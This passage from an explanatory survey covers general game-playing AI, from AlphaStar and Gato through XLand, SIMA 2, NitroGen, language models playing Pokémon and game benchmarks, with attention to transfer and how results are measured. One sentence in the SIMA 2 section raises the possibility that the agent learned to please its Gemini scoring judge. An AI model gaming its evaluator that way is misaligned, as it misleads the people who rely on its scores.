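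The team tested how much the limit on AlphaStar's action rate mattered by training versions with different limits. Halving the permitted rate hardly changed the rating, from 1,540 to 1,536, while cutting it to a tenth reduced the rating to 1,145. Removing the limit also lowered the rating, to 1,392, perhaps because the program spent its training refining fast manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies. These results count against the view that the final AlphaStar won mainly by speed. But the tests used one race on one map with shortened training, and the opponents were other programs, so they do not show how a faster AlphaStar would have done against people.

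An imitation-trained network won 96% of its games against the game's strongest built-in opponent when it could see everything its units saw in full detail, and 87% when it had to use the camera. A comparison of this kind is missing for OpenAI Five. Even with the camera, AlphaStar received a list of units and their properties, so it did not have to recognise them in an image. It could also select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can.

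TLO judged AlphaStar's control excellent and precise, but not beyond what a person could theoretically achieve. He noticed that the new version sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places at once. He was well placed to compare the two versions because he was a professional who had played against both, but he had also advised the team and co-authored the paper, so his judgment is not independent.

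### How far the methods carried over

Berner and colleagues suggest that their methods could master any continuous contest between two teams, as long as it can be "simulated in parallel across hundreds of thousands of instances". That condition excludes most work outside games. Vinyals and colleagues claim that AlphaStar's components have wide uses, but note that imitation needs many human demonstrations and that they used knowledge of StarCraft II to choose which features of human strategies to copy.

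OpenAI Five could also play alongside people without further training, although its team-mates had only ever been copies of itself. OpenAI had once considered staging such a match but had assumed that the system would need dedicated training for it. The heroes and rules were unchanged, so only the way the team-mates behaved was new.

OpenAI also used the software that trained OpenAI Five to teach a robotic hand to turn a block to a desired position. The hand's network trained entirely in simulation, where conditions varied randomly much as they had in the Dota 2 training, and then controlled a physical hand. The engineers had to build a simulator of the hand and train a new network, because nothing OpenAI Five had learned about Dota 2 was useful for the task.

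## Gato, XLand and SIMA 2: one network trained on many tasks

DQN and AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, which used one network with one set of weights for every task. According to *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Gato could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Scott Reed, Nando de Freitas and their colleagues trained it on 604 tasks.

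As a finished system, Gato was far more general than DQN or AlphaZero. But a network might manage 604 tasks because it has learned something they have in common, or because it is large enough to store 604 separate skills. The difference matters when the network has to learn a new task. If training on many tasks produces transfer, it should need less practice on the new one than an untrained network would. Otherwise it will need just as much.

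### How Gato turned every task into one sequence

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A language model splits text into tokens, gives each one a number, and learns to predict the next token from those before it. Gato's designers put every other kind of data into the same form. Each text token got a number from 0 to 31,999, and button presses were already whole numbers. The designers cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and fed the squares to the network row by row.

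Joint angles and torques vary continuously, so the designers rounded them to one of 1,024 levels between −1 and 1. If readings could fall outside that range, they first compressed them with

F(x) = sign(x) × log(100|x| + 1) / log(100 × 256 + 1),

which preserves small differences between low values and blurs high ones. A reading of 10, for example, becomes 0.68, which falls in level 860. The designers then added 32,000 so that the number would not clash with text, and Gato read it as token 32,860.

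For a game or a robot, the sequence followed the order of events: what the agent observed, what it did, what it observed next, and so on. Training adjusted the weights to reduce

− Σ m(l) × log p(s_l | s_1, …, s_{l−1}),

where s_l is the token in position l and p is the probability the network gave it. The factor m(l) is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. Gato therefore learned to continue text and choose actions, but not to predict what it would see. This was imitation, like the first stage of AlphaGo's training, and Gato never used a game's score to improve on its examples.

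Gato's observations did not always identify the task, because the same simulated arm might have to open a drawer or press a button. The team therefore gave Gato part of a successful demonstration at the start of each test.

### Where the demonstrations came from, and how closely Gato matched them

Of the 604 tasks, 596 were control tasks, and the other eight were collections of text and images. The control demonstrations came mostly from other programs. For each Atari game, the team trained a specialist by reinforcement learning and recorded its play. For DeepMind Lab, a collection of 3D mazes and puzzles, they recorded a single trained agent on every task, so some of Gato's breadth there was already present in the agent it imitated. For BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, the demonstrations came from a scripted bot that is included with the environment and solves its levels.

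The team rescaled the control scores so that 0% matched random play and 100% matched the expert. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, or about three-quarters, though results varied between groups of tasks.

| Group of tasks | Number | Gato's result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, a simulated robot arm | 45 | Above 50% of the expert's score on 44 tasks, above 80% on 35, above 90% on 3 |
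| DeepMind Control Suite, simulated bodies, using joint readings | 30 | Above 50% on 21 |
| DeepMind Control Suite, using images | 28 | Above 50% on 18 |
| BabyAI | 46 | Above 80% on nearly all |
| Atari | 51 | At least the average human score on 23 |

Gato's pass rate on Meta-World depends heavily on the threshold. It reaches at least half the expert's score on 98% of the tasks, but at least nine-tenths on only 7%.

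On the real robot arm, Gato stacked objects of unfamiliar shapes in 50% of attempts, while an earlier network trained only for stacking managed 49%. Training on hundreds of other tasks had not made Gato worse at stacking, but had not visibly helped either. On Atari, Gato did much worse than a specialist. It beat the average human score on 23 games, while a network of the same design that the team trained only on Atari did so on 44. The team thought a larger network might close this gap, but they had kept Gato to about 1.2 billion weights so that it could control the robot in real time.

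Gato learned these tasks from experts that had already done the trial and error. In Chollet's terms, the team had "bought" Gato's skill with data, and it would need an expert to demonstrate each new task.

### Gato's held-out tasks

The most direct evidence on transfer comes from four tasks that the team left out of training. Ideally, Gato would have learned each task from a few demonstrations at the start of its input sequence. But it could process only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for an informative set of demonstrations. The team instead fine-tuned it, adjusting its weights on a limited number of examples of the new task.

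The Gato researchers compared four starting points, using a smaller network of 364 million weights to reduce computation. One network had trained on all the other data, one only on tasks from the same group, and one only on text and images. The fourth started from random weights.

| Held-out task | Effect of training on all the data | Effect of training on text and images alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up: swing a pole upright on a moving cart | Best result, ahead of training on the same group | No benefit |
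| Assembly: fit a part onto a peg with a simulated arm | Best result, but by a smaller margin | Worse than random weights |
| Order of apples: collect apples in a 3D world in the right order | No better than training on the same group | Some benefit |
| Boxing, an Atari game | Worse than random weights | Worse than random weights |

*One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, an article from the education company deeplearning.ai, called the evidence that Gato might generalise "fascinating", because in three of the four cases the fine-tuned network beat one trained only on the new task. That comparison favours broad training, because practice on other simulated arms should help a network control a new one, even without Atari or image captions. The stricter comparison is with a network trained only on the same group of tasks. Against that network, the full range of data helped on only two tasks, one of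 them slightly.

The apples result is hard to interpret because training on DeepMind Lab alone already brought the network close to the maximum reward, so other data could add little. The benefit from text and images makes sense, since the task's 3D scenes look somewhat like photographs. The team suggested that other data didn't help with boxing because its screen looks too different from the rest of the data. This can't be the whole explanation, because training on other Atari games didn't help either.

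Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) had more success in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, where one network trained on 41 Atari games and then adapted quickly to five others. Training on some Atari games can therefore help a network learn others, at least under some training methods, and a single game was a small sample for concluding that it can't.

Gato's team also tested it on a new task with the real robot. All its stacking data showed red objects being placed on blue ones. The team recorded 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took under three hours, and fine-tuned Gato on them along with some simulated examples. Gato then succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the new task. This is the largest transfer effect in the Gato experiments and the least surprising, since the arm and the basic movement were the same. The team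 did not test whether training on the hundreds of unrelated tasks contributed.

*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) called Gato the first big attempt at a unified model for agents in robotics and simulated environments, but judged that it did not yet fully benefit from the shared training.

### XLand: millions of tasks in one simulated world

A year earlier, DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a 3D simulator that generates new tasks instead of relying on existing ones. Each task combines a landscape, a goal for each player and sometimes other players, who may be partners or opponents. Goals combine simple relations, such as being near a purple sphere or staying out of an opponent's sight, so a small set of relations yields a huge number of games.

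The agents learned by reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations. A separate procedure picked tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. Each new generation of agents began by imitating the best agent of the previous one. DeepMind reports that each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million combinations of game, world and co-players.

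Because an average can hide complete failures, the researchers compared the agents' scores at each percentile across the tasks. The final agents failed completely on only a small percentage of held-out tasks, all of which were also impossible for people. They could also take part in games they had not trained on, such as hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

XLand's agents often had no precise plan for a new game. They moved objects about until the arrangement satisfied the goal. This works because the agents receive the goal in a standard form and can tell whether they have met it. The same approach would work poorly for a task like cooking dinner. With 30 minutes of further training on a difficult new game, the agents improved quickly, while agents starting from scratch learned nothing in that time.

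XLand is good evidence that training on many tasks produces transfer among closely related ones. It provides little evidence about transfer to distant tasks, because the held-out games had the same physics, controls, simple objects and way of expressing goals as the training games. XLand agents never saw a menu, a written sentence or a photograph. Gato's tasks differed far more from one another, and transfer between them was correspondingly weaker.

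### AdA: learning within a few attempts

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind made XLand's successor more demanding by adding hidden rules to the simulator, which the agent, AdA, had to discover by experiment. For example, touching a black cube with a yellow sphere might turn both into a different object that the agent needs.

AdA got several attempts at each task. The environment reset after each attempt, but AdA kept its memory. Training rewarded it for doing well over the whole series, so it could benefit from using early attempts to find out how things worked. Its weights stayed fixed during a test, so any improvement came from what it had in memory. OpenAI Five and the KataGo networks could not learn from a defeat in a comparable way.

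The researchers tested AdA and human players on 30 hand-written, held-out tasks. Both improved with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as people's, especially in the first few attempts. The agent and the players differed systematically, so their scores were not directly comparable, and for one comparison the team rescaled each side's results by its own best score. The results support a claim about how fast AdA improved, but not about whether it played better than people.

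Breadth seems to have mattered within XLand, since agents trained on a larger pool of tasks did better on new ones. By Chollet's measure, though, AdA's efficiency depends on when we start counting its experience. It learns a new task in only a few attempts, but it had first practised an enormous number of similar tasks, and its developers had designed the generator that produced both the training tasks and most of what was new in the test tasks. The human players also had years of experience, though none of it in XLand.

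### SIMA: the same game controls as a person

Commercial video games offer more variety than any one simulator, because hundreds of companies design them for people. In March 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in several 3D games. The company trained it to imitate people, using only the screen image as input and keyboard and mouse actions as output.

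The SIMA researchers also ran a transfer test, which Gato had lacked. An agent trained on nine games did better than agents trained on one game each. Agents trained on all but one game did nearly as well on the missing game, on average, as a specialist trained only on that game. The result is encouraging, but the specialists set a low standard, and most of the instructions took only seconds to carry out. In later, harder tests, the same version of SIMA could do little in an unfamiliar game beyond opening the map or picking up an object right beside it.

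### SIMA 2: adding Gemini

The successor, described in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language and vision model. The team fine-tuned it on recordings of people playing, together with ordinary Gemini training data to preserve its ability to talk and reason. They then improved it by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check success. Training covered three research simulators and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3.

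SIMA 2 receives video frames, but no hidden data from the game, and writes its key presses and mouse movements as text. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar did not have to interpret a screen, so SIMA 2's interface removes a significant simplification. The computer scientist Julian Togelius, quoted in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, called playing in real time from images alone "hard mode".

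SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks in games it had trained on, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people. Google DeepMind (2025) noted that the first SIMA's figure came from a larger and much harder set of tests than the original set. The comparison with people depends partly on time limits, some as short as three seconds. The human players knew the games but often ran out of time, and they did better when the team removed the limits. SIMA 2 was weakest in combat and resource gathering.

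#### Success on games absent from training

The team measured transfer in two held-out games, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft. For Minecraft, they chose 50 tasks from a set called MineDojo. SIMA 2 beat its predecessor by more than ten percentage points in each game. In Minecraft it succeeded at least some of the time on 26 of the 50 kinds of task, while the first SIMA managed only digging up dirt and fighting a spider.

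To find out how hard these tasks were, the team recruited people who played video games but not ASKA or Minecraft. The team gave them written instructions on the controls and counted only their first attempts. They succeeded on about 32% of a sample of 25 ASKA tasks and 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks. The team concluded that SIMA 2's initial ability was approaching that of a person new to the game.

The team warns against reading much into the comparison, because people mostly failed by running out of time and the agent by exploring badly. They also found that a person stops being a newcomer within two or three tasks. The 32% and 19% therefore apply to a very brief stage of human learning, and an agent that matched them would still fall behind by the end of the first session unless it also learned as it played.

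SIMA 2 is also built on Gemini, so a game absent from its own training may still be covered in Gemini's. SIMA 2 never practised Minecraft, but Gemini had learned from the many texts and pictures about it online, and the team chose the game partly to see whether that knowledge would help. ASKA is a better test of novelty because it had been on sale only since June 2024, though it involves gathering, crafting and building, as several of the training games do.

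The team tried two less similar settings without measuring success rates. In The Gunk, a story-driven game with an unfamiliar suction tool, SIMA 2 played through the first 15 to 20 minutes while a person told it what to do at each stage. It worked out from on-screen text that it had to hold down a mouse button to use the tool. It could also navigate to named objects in lifelike scenes produced by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds.

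#### What came from Gemini and what came from games

Without game training, Gemini could hardly play. On the ten training environments, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, despite the team's considerable work on the prompts. Broad training on text and images was not enough to produce an agent that could use a keyboard and mouse well.

SIMA 2's pretraining supplied knowledge that the game recordings lacked. All the game training used English instructions, yet SIMA 2 could follow them in French, German and Mandarin. It understood emojis of an axe and a tree as a request to chop down a tree. Told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it went to the red one. The first SIMA had learned language only from its game recordings and was limited to their vocabulary. These examples are stronger evidence of transfer between very different kinds of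 data than anything in the Gato experiments, though they show more about understanding instructions than carrying them out.

The experiments do not show how much the collection of games contributed to SIMA 2's performance. SIMA 2 differs from its predecessor in its underlying model, its data and its use of reinforcement learning, and the team did not report how a Gemini agent trained on only one or two games performs in ASKA.

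Training on games also made Gemini worse at other tasks. In relative terms, the finished agent scored 8.4% lower than the original model on a coding test, 15.4% lower on a mathematics test and 19.5% lower on a science test. The team calls this a minor regression. Losing nearly a fifth of the science score seems more than minor, but it is far less severe than the total loss of conversational ability that other researchers have seen after training a model on actions alone.

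#### Practice in a new game

SIMA 2 can improve in a new game without further human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes tasks, a second scores a recording of each attempt from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA, where 50 was a passing score, SIMA 2 passed fewer than a quarter at first. It eventually passed all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with at least several hours' experience of the game.

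Those scores came from the same kind of Gemini judge that guided the training, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to get high scores from that judge. The retrained agent also did better in a separate check, in which a person gave the instructions. It advanced much further through ASKA than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour.

To measure transfer, the team also let SIMA 2 practise in city scenes generated by Genie 3 and then tested it in natural landscapes. It improved on most of the tasks there, which mainly involved finding things. As with XLand, practice helped with new places more clearly than with new kinds of activity.

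The SIMA Team reports that SIMA 2 still struggles with precise movements, complicated 3D scenes, and long tasks that need many steps of reasoning and checking. SIMA 2 also has a short memory because a longer one would slow its reactions.

Togelius found SIMA 2 interesting because earlier attempts to train one system on multiple games had not succeeded. But he and his colleagues set a much higher standard for general game playing in a paper covered by Popular Science in 2026 (*Humans can still beat AI at video games*). They want a system to play and win the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without training on any of them, in about the time a person would need. They wrote that researchers were "nowhere near solving" this problem. SIMA 2's evaluation measured only two games and used short tasks instead of whole games.

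### NitroGen and other broad agents

Researchers at NVIDIA and several universities used many more games in *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026), training a network on 40,000 hours of video from over 1,000 of them. Videos don't usually record which buttons the player pressed, but some players show a picture of their controller on the screen, and the team wrote software to read the button presses from it. NitroGen learned to imitate those button presses from the game's image. It does not take written instructions.

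The team also built a set of test games for measuring generalisation. When they fine-tuned NitroGen on a game it had not seen, it achieved up to 52% more successes than a network of the same design trained on that game from scratch. This is the best case, and the figure is relative, so a rise in success rate from 25% to 38% would count as a 52% improvement. The comparison has the same weakness as Gato's, because it shows that earlier training on games helped but not whether a thousand games were better than ten well-chosen ones.

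A result from ByteDance suggests that how closely the training games resemble a new game may matter more than how many there are. Its agent Lumine (2025) started from a vision and language model and trained on only one game, Genshin Impact. Without further training, it completed the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which is from the same company as Genshin Impact, and 100-minute missions in Wuthering Waves, which closely resembles Genshin Impact. The three games' similar menus, characters and missions make this a favourable case, but Lumine played for much longer stretches than SIMA 2's tasks involve.

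Developers now generally start from a model that has already learned from text and images, as the SIMA Team did. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still described Gato as the agent with the most diverse set of tasks, but identified the cost of training from scratch as an obstacle that such models help to remove. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) reports a single agent, built on such a model, for robot manipulation, navigation, video games and computer interfaces. The agent had already been trained to pick up objects. In simulated rooms it had not seen, it did so in 83% of attempts and beat a specialist that received exact data about the room.

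### "The Game is Over": the 2022 dispute

Gato set off an argument within days and led some forecasters to expect general AI sooner. De Freitas wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He meant that researchers had the basic approach to general AI and now had to make models bigger, safer, faster and more efficient, with better memory and more kinds of data. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that scaling was necessary but not enough, and some fundamental concepts were still missing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also rejected the idea that larger versions of such systems would be enough.

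Others doubted that Gato was a step towards generality. *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks* praised the engineering but found little of interest in a giant network doing what 600 smaller ones could do. A contributor to *A Generalist Agent*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, made the same observation more hopefully, saying that anyone who can build specialists for hundreds or thousands of tasks can now merge them into one model fairly easily.

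The view that Gato was many narrow skills stored in one network is close to right. Gato did worse on Atari than a network trained on Atari alone, and most of the transfer it showed was between similar tasks. The view has been less accurate as a prediction about broad training, since AdA, both versions of SIMA and NitroGen all benefited on new tasks from practice on others. SIMA 2 also used knowledge from text that no collection of single-game networks would have contained.

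The claim about scale is harder to assess because de Freitas's list was so long, but one robotics project gives it some support. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment collaboration pooled data from 22 types of robot. For robots with little data of their own, a fairly small network trained on the pool did much better than the methods their laboratories had been using. For robots with plenty of data, the small network did no better than one trained on that robot alone, but a far larger network built on a vision and language model outperformed the single-robot network. Gato's losses on Atari may also have come partly from its small size, as its developers suspected.

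Gemini's 7.0% is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a bigger model trained on more text and images would pick up everything else. SIMA 2 needed recordings of people playing, and then practice. De Freitas's list included new data and new modalities, so a defender could count SIMA 2 as a success for his programme. But the list covers most of what researchers might try, which leaves LeCun's side little to dispute. SIMA 2's short memory and trouble with long tasks are consistent with either account.

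## Language models playing Pokémon and unfamiliar video games

Since February 2025, AI companies and hobbyists have had general-purpose language models play Pokémon. As far as anyone has disclosed, these models did not receive the kind of game training that SIMA 2 needed. A model's weights stay fixed during play, so it can use only what it learned in earlier training and what it keeps in its context or notes as it plays.

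Claude and Gemini play Pokémon with the same weights they use to write letters and correct software. AlphaZero looks narrow by comparison because it used a separate network for each board game. A language model that finishes Pokémon seems to have applied a broad ability to a task its developers did not prepare it for.

However, finishing a game is not enough to establish this. The harness may have handled the parts of the task that the model does badly, and the model's training data may include some of the many walkthroughs fans have published since the 1990s.

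### How a language model plays Pokémon

In Pokémon Red and Blue, released for the Game Boy in 1996, the player explores towns and caves, catches creatures and trains them to fight. After beating eight gym leaders, the player faces the Elite Four and the champion in a final series of battles. FireRed is a remake of Red, and Crystal, Sapphire and Emerald are later games in the series.

The harness runs the game in an emulator and sends the model a screenshot, usually with some text. The model replies with a list of buttons, and the harness presses them and sends the next screenshot. In *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the game runs for 120 frames, about two seconds, between decisions so that animations and messages can finish. A full game takes thousands of these exchanges, more than a model can read at once, so the harness also has to shorten or summarise the history.

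Pokémon suits a model that needs time to think and repeated attempts. Opponents in a battle wait while the model thinks. Losing a battle sends the player back to an earlier place but does not end the game, so an agent that keeps trying can often get through. One Gemini agent played Yellow Legacy, a fan-made version of Pokémon Yellow, on its hard setting. It made 18 attempts at the first of the Elite Four and beat the champion on its fourth try.

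Early models had the most trouble seeing where they were. *Research Notes*, an account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red, calls the models' vision of the game "Really Bad". It estimates that getting Claude through Mt. Moon, an early cave, might take 50,000 steps and cost about $1,500. It also considers adding a second copy of Claude that would have a map and only give directions.

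### The runs and their harnesses

The table compares the best-known runs. Karten and colleagues, whose team includes the developer of the Gemini streams, describe the Gemini harnesses. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* gives the step counts for o3 and GPT-5. The blogger Qingze Hu discusses the Claude runs in *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the FireRed result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

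| Run | What the harness supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red, February 2025 | Text about the game's state, read from its memory, and a navigation tool | Reached the area of the third gym in about 35,000 actions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, May 2025 | Helper agents written by people, including one for path-finding and one for boulder puzzles | Finished |
| o3, Red, 2025 | The GPT_Plays_Pokemon stream's own harness | Finished in 18,184 steps |
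| GPT-5, Red, August 2025 | The GPT_Plays_Pokemon stream's own harness | Finished in 6,470 steps |
| Gemini, Yellow Legacy on hard mode, August 2025 | General tools with which the model wrote its own helper agents, scripts and notes | Finished after more than 160,000 turns |
| Gemini, Crystal, November 2025 | The same kind of general tools | Finished without losing an end-game battle |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed, 2026 | Screenshots only, according to Anthropic | Finished, with no published step count |
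| GPT-5.6 Sol, FireRed, 2026 | Screenshots only, according to OpenAI | Finished, with no step count in OpenAI's report |

The step counts cannot be used to rank the models. Some harnesses count each reply from the model as one step, even if it contains several button presses, while Karten and colleagues count every press. With a path-finding tool, a single step can take the character across a town. Yellow Legacy on hard mode is also a much harder game than Red. The drop from 18,184 steps to 6,470 is more informative because both runs used the same game and stream, but it measures the model's progress only if the harness stayed the same.

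Karten and colleagues report a better comparison from Pokémon Crystal, in which two models used the same harness. Gemini 3 Pro reached similar early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of the difference arose in a lighthouse where the player had to step into a pit to progress. Gemini 3 Pro avoided the pits at first, then tried one after safer ideas failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck on false assumptions and took 16,403 turns to earn the badge.

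For Blue, people watched the stream and wrote specialised helpers wherever Gemini struggled. From Yellow Legacy onwards, Gemini wrote its own, including a battle adviser that it revised repeatedly during the final fights. This moved work from the developers to the model, though not always successfully. At one point Gemini wrote a tool to choose a destination on a menu, called it in the wrong format, and lost 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours.

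### Finishing with screenshots alone

The Pokémon FireRed completions did without the most obvious kind of help, a complex harness. Anthropic says that earlier Claude models needed one and that Fable 5 finished the game with vision alone. Hu points out that Anthropic published no harness code, cost or number of attempts. The closest academic test Hu found, VideoGameBench, also gives models only screenshots and buttons. Its best models had completed 0.48% of its games, and none got past 0.9% of Pokémon Crystal.

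Both claims are fairly credible, although a rise from under 1% to a finished game would be very large and both come from companies describing their own products. Two companies report the same achievement, and an outside channel publicly streamed the run that OpenAI cites. Without the number of attempts, nobody can tell how reliably either model finishes the game.

A vision-only harness can still include guidance for the model. In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (2026), Hu describes removing two remaining pieces of guidance, a rule about what to put in the notes and a recommendation about how many buttons to press at once. The run stopped after 2,000 decisions, which took seven hours and cost about $94. Fable 5 progressed faster than in Hu's earlier FireRed run, which suggests that it did not need the guidance, though one run on a different game is weak evidence.

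### How much the harness contributes

To measure the harness's contribution, researchers have to change the harness while keeping the model and game fixed. Karten and colleagues did this for the opening of Emerald, which they divided into 31 milestones ending at the third gym. Their minimal harness gave the model the screen, a text map of its surroundings and the buttons. Their self-refining harness started out the same, but at regular intervals the model reviewed its recent play and rewrote its own instructions, helper agents, scripts and notes. The table gives median results.

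| Model | Minimal harness | Self-refining harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% of milestones for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Gemini Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42, in the best variant |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3–13% for a similar or higher cost |

The strongest model got almost as far without the extra tools in the harness but used more resources. The weakest model did worse with the tools than without them. The effect of a harness therefore depends on whether the model can use it, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

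Even the minimal harness gave more help than its name implies. Because the models were poor at judging positions in an image, it supplied a text map taken from the game's memory. The map marked walls, walkable squares and people, and extended slightly beyond the edge of the screen. The experiment never removed the map, so the results don't show how much it helped. The early game also has fewer long puzzles and difficult battles than the rest.

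*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference, built the same kind of control into a benchmark. It tested 13 models on six well-known games, using a harness made of modules that researchers can switch on or off separately. The perception module turns the screen into text, the memory module keeps information from earlier in the game, and the reasoning module supports thinking before a move. If a model scores 30 with perception on and 10 with it off, and nothing else has changed, the module contributed 20 points for that model on that game. The contribution may differ when memory is also on, because a record of past positions is of little use to a model that misread them.

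The slides for *Lmgame Bench* report that models had trouble reading even simple boards from images in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and in Tetris, Candy Crush and 2048. The harness therefore gave them a grid of characters or a list such as "Block at (2,3)". This removes visual perception, a real part of the task, as the structured data did for OpenAI Five. In Super Mario, the harness also pauses the game until the model answers, and the model can ask to jump for a set number of frames, such as ten. The models often described correctly how Mario should clear a pipe but then failed to choose an action that would do it. This gap between planning and acting would be hard to detect from a final score alone.

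The slides also report that training a model on Sokoban and Tetris improved its performance on a variety of other tasks. This is evidence of transfer, and unlike a harness, training changes the model itself.

### What the model has read about the game

In Hu's FireRed run, Fable 5 wrote down the name of an item, Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game showed it. This is direct evidence that the model recalled the item from text it had learned. Hu estimates in *The Brave Wanderer* that memorised walkthroughs accounted for half of the model's fluent play, though that share is a guess.

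Having read about a game is a legitimate advantage in ordinary use, as it is for a person with a guidebook, but it isn't enough to finish the game. Claude 3.7 and its contemporaries could draw on decades of writing about Pokémon Red, and they still got lost in caves. The later completions therefore reflect better vision, memory and planning as well as recall. On Chollet's account, however, knowing the route counts as built-in knowledge, and finishing a game whose solution the model has read is weak evidence that it could learn a new one.

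Chollet and Togelius required that test problems be new to a system's developers. This is not enough for a language model, because its training text may include the full solution to a game its developers never thought about. In his talk *Measuring AGI* (2025), Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize asked what beating Pokémon proves and proposed testing with games that nobody has seen.

As an intermediate step, Hu gave Fable 5 the same harness and 2,000 turns on Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made Pokémon game released in January 2026. The game was too recent for the model to have memorized its map. But the model would still know how the menus work and which creatures are strong against which, so the run tests exploration much more than learning new rules.

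### GVGAI-LLM: games with their rules written out

Togelius and his colleagues have adapted their General Video Game AI competition for language models. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the competition's 118 small two-dimensional games, many of them modelled on arcade games. The harness turns each screen into a grid of characters and translates the rules into sentences, such as one saying that touching a key picks it up. At every step the model receives the rules, the grid, its position and the available actions, and chooses one action. In the standard setting it has no record of earlier steps.

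Li and colleagues first ran GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, on all 118 games. It won 10% of its attempts. They then tested nine models on six games, with five levels per game and five runs per level. The table shows the win rates of four models next to those of OLETS, which searches ahead with a simulator and has won the competition.

| Game | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | OLETS |
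|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 8% | 80% | 16% | 80% | 100% |
| Boulderdash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| Escape | 4% | 44% | 36% | 96% | 68% |
| Sokoban, generated levels | 0% | 52% | 28% | 68% | 24% |
| Sokoban, levels by people | 0% | 0% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Zelda | 0% | 72% | 8% | 76% | 76% |
| Average | 2% | 41% | 15% | 54% | 54% |

Togelius was blunt about this work in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." That is fair for most of the nine models but not for Gemini 3 Flash, which matched the average of OLETS, a competition-winning program. Gemini did this without a memory or the simulator that OLETS had. Its complete failure at Boulderdash is still important because winning that game takes careful planning. The levels are large, the enemies are fast, and boulders can trap a player who digs in the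 wrong order.

The failures were often spatial. Models confused rows with columns or walked repeatedly into a wall between them and a key. Some lost track of their own character when its symbol on the grid changed after it picked up the key, even though the prompt explained the change.

GVGAI-LLM can limit models' prior exposure to its games because each game is a short description in a formal language, and people or programs can write new ones at any time. However, the published scores come from existing public games, including versions of famous titles, so they do little to rule out prior exposure. The prompt also states the rules, so the test measures how well a model applies rules, not whether it can discover them.

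A model that remembers nothing from one step to the next cannot learn from its mistakes either. Li and colleagues also tested six of the models with a record of earlier states and actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 16% to 64% on Aliens but fell from 36% to 8% on Escape, while o3-mini fell from 52% to 16% on generated Sokoban levels. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The longer record therefore did not reliably help these models, and they still carried nothing over from one attempt to the next.

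### AI GameStore: two minutes with a popular game

For *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) chose popular, well-rated games from the charts of Apple's App Store and Steam, the largest shop for computer games, keeping only those that a person could play within a few minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a simplified version of each, and the researchers played it and asked for corrections. This took about half an hour per game and produced 100 games.

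The researchers recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for 120 seconds per game, so about ten people played each game. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game three times. The harness paused the game every second and sent the model a description of the game, recent screenshots and the model's own notes. The model replied with actions for each fifth of the next second.

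For each game, Ying and colleagues set the median human score to 100 and raised any model score below 1 to 1. They combined each model's scores across the games with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. The best model scored 8.5.

This kind of average responds strongly to complete failures. Suppose a model scores 20, 20 and 0 on three games. The zero counts as 1, so the geometric mean is

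(20 × 20 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 7.4,

while the ordinary average of 20, 20 and 1 is 13.7. The real results had a similar shape. On 30–40% of the games, the models stayed below 1% of the human median. On most of the others they reached 10–30%, and on a handful of easy ones they beat it. The paper's summary puts the best models below 10% of the human average on most games, but the 8.5 describes the whole collection better than it describes a typical game. Atari's mean scores hid failures behind a few huge successes, and the geometric mean has the opposite tendency.

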